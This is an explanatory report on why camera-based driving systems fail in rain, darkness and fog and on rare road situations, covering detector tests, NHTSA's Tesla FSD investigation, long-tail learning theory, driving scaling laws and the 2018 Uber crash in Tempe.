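Deformable DETR had the longest range of the five models on the clear day and by far the shortest on the rainy night, while GLIP went from the shortest to the longest. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but choosing the detector with the best clear-day score would have meant picking the worst one for the rainy night. These rankings do not follow the linear relationship between original and shifted accuracy that Miller and colleagues found for most shifts.

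GLIP detected the car reliably at ten times Deformable DETR's distance. All five detectors received the same images, so Deformable DETR's shorter range came from failing to use information in the images, not from the sensor. None of these models was trained on rainy nights, so it is unknown how much farther away a detector with such training could detect the car.

On the rainy night, the detectors' average ranges for the pedestrian were between 5 and 24 metres. At 25 mph on a wet road, a car with a half-second delay before braking needs about 21 metres to stop, and only GLIP's range exceeded that. Streetlights helped four of the five detectors find the car, but all five had shorter ranges for the pedestrian under streetlights. *Perception Characteristics Distance* also reports results for five models that outline objects pixel by pixel, and their average range for the pedestrian on the rainy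 night was zero.

Average precision partly hides these differences. On the rainy night, DyHead scored higher than GLIP on that measure (0.144 against 0.133), although GLIP's reliable range was 16 metres longer. A planner needs the reliable range because it determines whether the vehicle still has time to brake.

Jiang and colleagues had no images from a clear night, so their results do not separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. The paper gives the rainfall as 64 millimetres an hour, but its supplement gives 20 and 40. The experiment also used only one car and one dummy, a narrow sample of what a driver meets.

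### Pedestrians at night

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested complete cars in the dark. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), earlier IIHS research found that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

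In the new test, described in Streetsblog's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025), researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips placed much like those on road workers' clothing. The researchers repeated the runs with no road lighting, with half the federally recommended level, and with the full level.

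*High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* (Zino, 2025) reports that the Honda CR-V hit a dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester avoided it in every run but one. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with reflective strips at any level of lighting, and the Honda also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time.

Reflective strips send more light back to the camera, so a shortage of light cannot explain these failures. The bright strips may have saturated some pixels and hidden the dummy's outline, or the braking systems may have been trained on too few examples of people who appear at night as glowing bands. The test does not show which explanation is correct, but the Forester's results show that a production car can brake for most of these dummies. Some braking systems may have more trouble recognising people who wear reflective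 clothing to be seen by drivers.

Production cars also have trouble with water on the windscreen. Autonomous Vehicle International describes an American Automobile Association test in which a roof-mounted jet sprayed water in front of the camera. The cars struck a stationary target in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and lane keeping was ineffective in 69% of runs at 72 km/h. None of the cars warned that its performance had dropped. A pressurised jet is harsher than most rain, but a car that cannot detect such an obvious obstruction is unlikely to detect a milder one.

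### Crashes at dawn and dusk

Crash records should show whether these weaknesses matter in traffic. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. Of the 2,100, 1,099 involved Level 4 vehicles, which are designed to drive themselves within approved conditions, and the rest involved driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. The researchers matched Level 4 crashes with similar human ones and calculated an odds ratio for each condition. For dawn and dusk, this is

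(odds that a Level 4 crash happened at dawn or dusk) / (the same odds for matched human crashes).

The ratio was 5.25 for dawn and dusk and 0.335 for rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras adjust too slowly to changing light, and that long shadows and reflections cause errors in the perception software. They attribute the good result in rain partly to radar and to combining several sensors.

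News reports turned the first figure into a crash risk five times that of a human driver, which the comparison does not establish. It starts from vehicles that have already crashed, so it depends on when each group drives. Suppose self-driving fleets covered 20% of their distance at dawn and dusk, and human drivers 8%. Even if automation made no difference to the risk at any hour, the odds ratio would be

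(0.20/0.80) / (0.08/0.92) ≈ 2.9.

In the supplement to their study, Abdel-Aty and Ding themselves call the number of accidents per distance travelled crucial.

The unmatched data also show the opposite pattern for dawn and dusk, when 3.5% of all crashes involving automation happened, against 4.9% of crashes involving human-driven vehicles. In rain, the shares were 11% for automation and 5% for human-driven vehicles. Matching can legitimately reverse such a comparison, and the 3.5% includes driver-assistance systems, which people use mostly on motorways. But 3.5% of 2,100 is only about 74 crashes, so the ratio of 5.25 is based on few cases.

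Another problem is that humans were often driving the automated vehicles. In 72% of the rear-end crashes in which a Level 4 vehicle hit a human-driven one, the Level 4 vehicle was in manual mode. Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly* reports that the researchers acknowledged having limited information about automation levels and which systems were active. The crashes also date from 2016 to 2022 and come mainly from California, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024). The study gives a reason to test cars at dusk, but it is weak evidence about how today's robotaxis perform at that time of day.

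### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The fullest public record of cameras failing in poor visibility comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies entirely on cameras and steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

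In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The filing lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that the victim was a 71-year-old woman in Arizona who had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare. Tesla settled her family's lawsuit in June 2026 on undisclosed terms.

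By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary stage, states that in the crashes reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late warnings. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

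Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. The opening document extends the agency's concern to the updated version of the warning system and lists six more incidents for review. NHTSA also suspects that crashes went unreported, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

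A typical driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, and a car at 100 km/h covers 69 metres in that time. Braking on a dry road takes another 55 metres, for a total of 124 metres. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a warning issued only when the camera loses sight of a specific obstacle comes too late, so the system has to react to the fog itself.

The latest public filing is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026. It excludes conditions that a car can counter itself, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights. The investigators ask why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. They also ask how many misses and false alarms two versions of the warning software produced, and how many training examples showed fog, glare or dust. If the warning software is a trained network, as these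 questions suggest, an unfamiliar kind of fog could cause both the driving network and the system meant to monitor it to fail.

The investigators have reason to ask about false alarms, because a system that reacts to every patch of haze will brake or hand over control too often, and drivers will learn to ignore it. On the day NHTSA sent the letter, it closed a separate inquiry into 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking because the demonstrated hazard was low (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That decision suggests that, within limits, false braking did less harm than the missed obstacles in the visibility cases.

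Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires the distance driven. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the monthly distance driven in each driving mode, but not for the distance driven in fog or glare, so even a full answer would not show whether FSD crashes more often than human drivers in the same conditions. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. By early December 2026, there was no news of a recall or of the investigation closing. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be September 2027.

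### Cameras alone, or with radar and lidar

Tesla argues for using only cameras partly because people drive by sight on roads designed for sight. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car, so a very large fleet can collect training data. NHTSA's letter quotes Tesla's statement that its fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes. Adding a second kind of sensor also creates conflicting readings. When Tesla dropped radar in 2021, its chief executive, Elon Musk, asked which sensor to believe when radar and vision conflict, and argued that vision is much more precise.

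Sensors can disagree in bad weather. Suppose that in fog, a camera misses a stopped car half the time and a radar misses it 10% of the time, independently. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses the stopped car only 5% of the time, but it also brakes for false alarms from both sensors. A car that brakes only when both report an obstacle has fewer false alarms but misses the stopped car 55% of the time. A trained network can do better than either rule by learning when to trust each sensor, provided that it was trained on similar weather. Many systems that combine sensors have been developed on the assumption that their training data covers the weather they will meet.

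Radar and lidar help most when a camera captures no usable information, which is the main argument for Waymo's combination of sensors. Fog and glare can blind a camera while hardly affecting radar, so a camera and a radar are less likely to fail together than two cameras are. Electrek, which is strongly critical of Tesla's approach, says condensation can also form inside the camera housing, and a software update can't remove it.

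Tesla disputes that the limits are so firm, and stated in 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. If this means that the network receives raw values from the camera chip instead of a processed image, it could recover details that the processing discards, but not differences between pixels that had already reached their maximum value or contrast that fog removed before the light reached the lens.

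Some people at Tesla seem to have thought radar was useful. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document is not public, and its title alone is weak evidence. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek, engineers warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Musk later conceded in a private message that combining high-resolution radar with vision would be better than using vision alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available at the time.

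More sensors do not guarantee better results. In the IIHS test, the Forester's braking system used two forward cameras and no forward radar, while the Honda and Mazda combined a camera with radar. The Forester did far better, at least on clear, dark nights at 25 mph. The software that interprets the sensor data can matter more than the number of sensors, as long as the sensors capture the necessary information.

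In thick fog, a camera may not see far enough for normal driving speeds, but a camera-only car can still drive safely by slowing down, as careful human drivers do. It trades speed for cheaper sensors. To slow down enough, the car has to measure how far it can see, and in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD often did not detect that its view had deteriorated. Musk has nevertheless written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA has asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which are needed to set a safe speed for each condition.

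## The long tail and why rare cases are learned poorly

A fleet that drives all year records plenty of darkness and some fog, so its engineers can train on both. They may have one or two recordings of a horse loose on a motorway, or none. Cameras and lidar can capture a horse well, but the network has few examples to learn from, and those few have little effect on training because most of the data is ordinary driving.

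### What makes a distribution long-tailed

Suppose someone lists every kind of situation a car can meet, from most to least common, with probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on. The weight of the tail below a small probability q is

M(q) = the sum of all pᵢ that are smaller than q.

A distribution is long-tailed if M(q) stays large even when q is very small. For training, a natural choice of q is 1/n, where n is the number of recorded examples, because a kind with that probability appears about once in the recordings.

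The usual model of a long tail is the Zipf distribution, in which the probability pᵢ of the i-th most common kind of case is proportional to 1/i^β, and a smaller β means a heavier tail. With β = 1 and 50,000 kinds, the most common kind has a probability of 8.8%, and the kinds rarer than 1 in 50,000 together make up 21%. By contrast, if each kind is half as likely as the one before, the kinds rarer than 1 in 50,000 together make up 0.003%, and a developer with 50,000 examples could nearly ignore them.

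A case can be rare because it involves a rare object, such as a combine harvester, or rare conditions, such as snow in a mild climate. It can also be a rare combination of common elements, as with the truck carrying traffic lights. Other situations never appear in the recordings.

Combinations are the hardest to cover because each added factor multiplies their number. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives the number of possible states as the product of the number of values that each factor can take. If there are ten factors, such as weather, road layout and traffic, and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. A fleet that met a new combination every second for 447,000 hours, about the size of the largest dataset discussed below, would cover 16% of them. A network does not need a training example of every combination. If it can detect cyclists and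 cope with rain, it may well detect a cyclist in rain without an example. Combinations that change the right action, like a stop sign on a truck, are more dangerous.

Which situations are missing also depends on the dataset. *OpenLongTail* (2026) compared driving data from NVIDIA and Waymo and found that scenes such as police officers or workers directing traffic by hand were largely absent from the Waymo data it used but much better covered in the NVIDIA data.

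### Rare objects in driving datasets

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) measured the imbalance for objects and scenes. Annotators checked each of 423,798 frames from 11 established driving datasets for 90 rare classes, including wheelchairs, harvesters, firefighters and loose animals. They spent more than a minute on each frame, over 7,000 hours in total.

Of the 90 classes, 30 each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation frames (0.07%), and some appear in fewer than 50. Only one of the 11 datasets, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, contains all 90 classes. BDD100K, a general driving dataset with 100,000 images, contains 80, and the frames from nuScenes contain 56.

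Datasets of unusual scenes make rare objects look more common than they are. The classes in CODA, a well-known dataset of this kind, are about a tenth as frequent as the ordinary classes in BDD100K, but CODA's scenes were chosen because they contained odd objects. SearchAD's classes, counted without such selection, are often ten times rarer than CODA's.

These are counts of frames, so one slow tractor in a video can be counted many times. The counts also depend on where people drove and what they photographed. For example, the traffic-sign collection supplies 76% of the training images of caravan trailers.

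A company may also own recordings of a rare object without being able to find them. Embacher and colleagues tested how well eight models could find images that matched a written description. The best model averaged 14.27%, where 100% means ranking every relevant image above every irrelevant one. When asked for cows, all eight returned at least one picture of a traffic sign with a cow on it. Small objects were the hardest to find. One model scored 13.5% on the largest third of objects and 1.5% on the smallest third.

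### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody can count the kinds of situation missing from a dataset, but there is a simple way to estimate their total probability. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. If f₁ of the kinds in n independent observations appear exactly once, then

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

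This is because an observation picked at random from the n already made has probability f₁/n of being the only one of its kind. The next observation relates to those n in almost the same way as the picked one relates to the other n − 1, so the probability that it is of a new kind is about f₁/n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and proves that its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n. The typical error is therefore below 0.8/√n.

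Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 300 of them are each the only example of their kind. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 3%, give or take 0.8 percentage points. If the fleet logs 1,000 such events a day, we should expect nearly 30 new kinds the next day.

Two choices can distort the estimate. The first is counting video frames instead of events. Even a single harvester fills dozens of consecutive frames, so almost no kind of situation appears only once, and the formula wrongly implies that nothing is missing. The second is how finely engineers divide situations into kinds. A fleet has probably recorded "animal on road" many times, but it may have recorded "horse on a motorway at dusk" only once.

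Pal and colleagues show how strong this second effect can be. They extend the idea to kinds with too few examples by adding up the probability of every kind with fewer than a chosen number, such as five. They divided recordings from body-worn motion sensors first by activity, such as walking, and then also by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With the finest division, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found a similar share in records of 275 hospital admissions, which is unsurprising for such a small sample. They did not test driving data.

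Even a good estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen kinds, not what they are or how dangerous they would be.

### How little a rare case counts in training

Training minimises average loss, so a kind of situation with probability p contributes only p times its own loss. Suppose p is one in a million and the model fails every time, with a large loss of 10. The rare case adds 0.00001 to the average. If the loss on ordinary driving is 0.1, reducing it by a hundredth of one percent lowers the average as much as eliminating the loss on the rare case.

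Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. A system might fail on every variation of this scene and still have an acceptable average time between failures. They argue that safety requires a system to handle each kind of scene, and that failing every time a scene occurs is much worse than making an isolated error.

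A network may still learn a rare case that has little weight in the training loss. As the network learns ordinary driving, the loss on ordinary driving shrinks, and the rare case makes up a growing share of the remaining loss. If the ordinary loss could fall to zero, only the rare case would be left to learn. How well the network learns the rare case depends on how much ordinary examples keep changing the parameters after the network has learned to handle them.

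### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng tried to put this disturbance into a theorem. At each training step, the procedure estimates the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters, by averaging over n examples. Let Yᵢ be the gradient from example i for one parameter. The ordinary estimate is

g = (1/n) × (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ).

Now let a share ρ of all examples be safety-critical, and let h be the same sum with the gradient of every normal example replaced by zero. Liu and Feng make two assumptions. The gradients of normal examples average out to zero, so g and h have the same expected value. And the squared gradient is independent of whether an example is safety-critical, so a share ρ of the average squared gradient survives in h. It follows that

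variance of g ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of h.

With ρ = 10⁻⁶, the ordinary estimate is at least a million times as noisy as the filtered estimate and needs a million times as many examples to be equally precise. The filtered estimate already needs about 1/ρ examples to include one critical example, so the ordinary estimate needs on the order of 1/ρ².

The assumption that the gradients of normal examples average to zero is plausible for training simulated road users to provoke a car under test, the case Liu and Feng know best, because long stretches of normal traffic contain no information about how to do that. For a driving network, the assumption fits best in the middle of training, once the network has learned normal driving but not yet the rare cases. Earlier, normal examples are still teaching it what roads and cars look like, so their average gradient is far from zero. At the end, when the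 total loss is at a minimum, the gradients of normal and critical examples cancel. If the network cannot satisfy both, the two gradients are equal and opposite rather than zero.

Liu and Feng defend the independence assumption mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random and the network is equally wrong about everything. By the time the normal gradients average out to zero, however, they should also be smaller than those from situations the network still gets wrong. If a typical gradient is r times as large on a critical example as on a normal one, the factor falls from 1/ρ to roughly

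1 + 1/(ρr²).

For ρ = 10⁻⁶ and r = 100, this is about 100 instead of a million. For r = 1,000, it is 2. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption is strictly required in practice. Without them, the effect has the same direction but can be much smaller. The theorem supports the claim that normal data add noise, but the factor of a million is close to a worst case.

Filtering is also difficult. Liu and Feng warn against keeping only crashes, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Even in a crash recording, much of the driving is ordinary.

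In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a later version of the argument, Liu and Feng (2024) add that methods for rebalancing classes usually handle ratios below about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves ratios above a million to 1. The problem also grows as a system improves, since a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from. They consider the shape of the distribution "not essential" because the rarity of the events matters whether or not their distribution has a long tail. That is right for a single kind of event, but the shape does affect how fast the total error falls as a network learns one kind after another.

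### Noise from ordinary driving

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives a reason why examples of ordinary driving might never stop disturbing the network's parameters. Many scenes allow several good actions, such as changing lanes now or a moment later, but each recording contains only one. Every such example therefore pushes even a network that has learned the correct probabilities towards the action that driver took.

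One analysis uses an artificial dataset in which 90% of examples are of one common type, each randomly given one of two equally correct labels. The other 10% consists of many different rare examples. Each rare example has one fixed label, and the probabilities of these examples follow a Zipf distribution. A small network learns by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts its parameters slightly after each example.

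Take a rare example with probability p. Over T steps it appears about pT times, and each time it pushes a particular weight in the right direction, so the signal grows as pT. The common examples push the same weight back and forth at random. If the input has d dimensions, each random push has a size of about 1/√d, and T of them add up to about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

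For the network to learn the example reliably, this has to reach about 1, which requires T to be at least on the order of

1/(d × p²).

With d = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁶, a case takes a billion steps to rise above the noise, by which time the network has seen it about a thousand times. The noise matters only for cases rarer than about 1/d, which here is one in a thousand. A more common case would rise above the noise by the time it first appeared.

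If the network has learned every kind down to a certain rank, its remaining error is the total probability of the kinds below that rank. For a Zipf distribution with β above 1, this error falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)), where T is the number of training steps. Without the noise, learning a kind with probability p would take only the roughly 1/p steps needed for it to appear, and the error would fall as T^(−(β−1)/β). The table gives the extra training needed to halve the error in each case.

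| β | Exponent without label noise | Data needed to halve the error | Exponent with label noise | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 0.25 | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times | 0.1 | 1,024 times |

A heavy tail is therefore expensive even with perfect labels, and the noise squares the expense.

Both posts appeared on the website of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems. *Driving The Long Tail* promotes Meteor, a Mobileye tool that identifies the kinds of scene where a model fails, then finds or generates more examples of them. Mobileye therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that simply collecting more data is too slow. This does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the accompanying evidence.

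Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that, according to the "Chinchilla law" for language models, error falls with the number of training examples with an exponent below 0.1. They take this as a match for their result with β = 1.25. The law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which models the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of text, and E the part of the loss that no model can remove. (This β is unrelated to the Zipf exponent.) The fitted exponents were about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) both report. The second of these, a replication attempt, disputes the exact data exponent. Values below 0.1 look more like those from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, who used a different formula.

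Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that a hundredfold reduction in error takes 10²⁰ times as much data at an exponent of 0.1. At an exponent of 0.28, the same reduction takes about ten million times as much data, and applies only to the part of the loss above E. Collecting ten million times as much data is still out of reach for most fleets, so the practical warning holds. But theory and measurement no longer appear to agree, because an exponent of 0.28 would correspond to a Zipf exponent of about 2.3, a much lighter tail.

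They also attribute the slow rate to "fundamental information-theoretic limits", but their example contradicts this. Each rare case in it has one fixed label, so a program that stored every rare case could answer correctly after seeing it once. The extra factor comes from how SGD uses the data.

A different optimiser might therefore do better. Adam and its variant AdamW, which engineers use for many large networks, divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. In this construction, that rescales signal and noise equally, so their ratio does not change. But if some parameters responded almost only to the rare input, ordinary driving would add little noise to their gradients, and Adam would enlarge their small steps. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that larger batches do not help, by a similar analysis.

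Resampling avoids the noise problem, at least in theory. If engineers show the network the one-in-a-million example once in every thousand steps, it needs about a thousand steps instead of a billion. They still have to record the case first, which takes about a million examples, and showing a network the same harvester a thousand times may teach it only about that harvester. Mobileye's proposal takes the same approach, training on the kind of scene with the highest average loss, but tries to supply many variations of that scene instead of repeating one recording.

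### Why rare examples have to be memorised

If storing an example is the quickest way to learn a rare case, accurate networks should memorise. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved a version of this and gave memorisation an exact meaning. For a training example, it is

P(the trained model labels it correctly) − P(the model would do so if trained without it).

If a detector recognises the harvester in a photograph after 95% of training runs that include the photograph and after 10% of those that leave it out, the score is 0.85.

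Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subgroups whose frequencies have a long tail. Suppose a subgroup appears once among n training examples. If its true frequency is about 1/n, learning it lowers the error on future data by about 1/n, but if it is far rarer, learning it gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from one example which is the case. In a long-tailed distribution, the subgroups with frequencies near 1/n together make up too much of the data to ignore, so the best strategy is to fit every one-off example, even though some will be useless.

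If 50,000 training examples are drawn from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with β = 1, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next example also has about a 17% chance of coming from a subgroup absent from the training data. With ten equally common labels, a guess about such an example would be right a tenth of the time, so even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%. A learner that fails to fit the training examples that are alone in their subgroup has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

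Differentially private training, which limits how much any single example can influence a model, offers some evidence that memorisation improves accuracy. It largely prevents memorisation, and Feldman cites a study in which it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Limiting memorisation also tends to reduce accuracy most on rare subgroups, and Feldman's theory accounts for the same pattern in compressed networks. A car maker that shrinks a network to fit the vehicle's computer should therefore check accuracy on rare classes separately, because average accuracy may hardly change.

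The theorem assumes that the model cannot work out a subgroup's label from other subgroups, and that fitting one member of a subgroup helps with the other members. A detector can often infer something about a new kind of tractor from familiar ones, so the 7-point figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theories extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues more optimistically that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. This would matter a great deal for driving, where much of the tail consists of combinations.

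A network that memorises rare examples also memorises mislabelled ones, because it cannot distinguish a one-off example with a wrong label from one with a correct label. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, fitting wrong labels was enough to make a network fragile. The training that helps a car recognise a harvester from a single earlier example may therefore also make the car easier to fool.

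### What the driving scaling laws measure

Two large studies have measured how driving models improve with more data or computing power. Neither supports an exponent as low as 0.1, but they didn't measure performance on rare cases.

The larger study, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict how road users will move. The models took tracked objects, maps and traffic lights as input instead of camera images. The loss fell roughly as a power of the amount of computation C, and it was best to increase model size in proportion to C^0.63 and the number of training examples in proportion to C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model would therefore be about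 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as much data.

With the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models need many examples to learn the less common ways of driving. The loss curve also flattened towards a constant. This may be because traffic is inherently unpredictable, or only because the dataset was limited and its records of tracked objects lacked some details.

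Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained NVIDIA models that map camera images directly to a path, on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They measured how far the predicted position was from the human driver's after three seconds. Rescaled so that the largest error equals 1, the result fitted

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × (hours)^(−0.396).

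Naumann and colleagues estimate that improving on the 8,192-hour model by 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and by 5% about 273,000. These amounts are large despite the fast exponent of 0.4 because the error includes a constant that more data does not reduce. At 8,192 hours, only about 7% of the error still shrinks with data, so a 5% improvement has to remove about three quarters of that part. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so some of the constant comes from the size of the network rather than from driving itself.

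They also reported results by manoeuvre. The table gives those for the smaller network with one camera.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Error with 8,192 hours | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 91.8% | 0.88 m | −0.41 |
| Turning | 5.2% | 1.73 m | Fitted with a different formula |
| Changing lane | 3.0% | 1.54 m | −0.35 |

The less common manoeuvres have nearly twice the error, and the error on lane changes falls more slowly as data is added. Rarity may be only part of the reason, since turning is also harder than driving straight. Lane changes are also much more common than the rare cases this section is about. They make up 3% of the data, while a third of SearchAD's classes each appear in less than 0.07% of frames.

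Waymo's study comes closer to testing the tail in its simulator runs, which used scenarios that the researchers selected to be interesting and varied. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell steadily as computing power increased. But the study reports one total for all scenarios, so if every model failed on a rare kind of scenario, those failures would be included in the constant that the failure curve approaches.

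Naumann and colleagues found no such steady improvement in simulation. On two highway routes with little traffic, their models drove about a kilometre before leaving the road, and training on more than 256 hours of data did not extend that distance. They attribute this partly to imitation learning, since a car that drifts enters positions that good human drivers rarely recorded. The model's own errors therefore put it in situations, such as the edge of a lane, where it has few examples of how to recover.

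A direct test of the theory would group scenes by their known frequency, down to one in a million, and plot error against dataset size for each group. The closest result so far is from a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

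## Rare situations on the road: recognising them and responding correctly

A network trained on few examples of a rare situation may fail to recognise it. A car can also recognise the situation but do the wrong thing, like a driver who sees a flooded road and drives into it. Here, a car recognises a situation if its software represents the facts a careful driver would act on.

Suppose engineers could correct the software's description of a scene and leave everything else unchanged. If the car would then act properly, it had failed to recognise the situation. If it would still act wrongly, the fault lies in its response. The total risk is

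P(wrong action) = P(not recognised) × P(wrong | not recognised) + P(recognised) × P(wrong | recognised).

A hypothetical car overlooks 10% of closed lanes and drives into all of those. It also enters 20% of the lanes it recognises as closed, so it enters 28% of closed lanes in total. Halving the number it overlooks would lower this total to 24%, while halving the rate at which it enters lanes it recognises as closed would lower it to 19%. A developer who assumes that every failure is a perception failure could spend a lot on labelled images for a small gain.

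The test is harder to apply to an end-to-end model, which may have no explicit description of what the car recognised. Investigators then have to infer this from what the car did.

### The changing labels in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the software's computations in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

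| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
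| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The predictions changed with the labels because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. Estimating a speed takes at least two positions:

speed = (position now − earlier position) / time between them.

Each time the label changed, the software had only one position to work from, so it treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough to build up a history, the software predicted her path from that history and a typical goal for the class, and it expected vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane. Neither method predicted that she would cross the road. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 7 metres in 5.2 seconds, so someone well outside the car's lane when the software assumes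 she is stationary can be in front of the car when it arrives.

By the test above, this was a failure of recognition, although the sensors had detected her in time. The Board found that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the system might have predicted her path wrongly even if it had classified her as a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

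The software also responded poorly. When it predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had added because of false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph. The Board gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

### Recalls of Waymo and Zoox robotaxis

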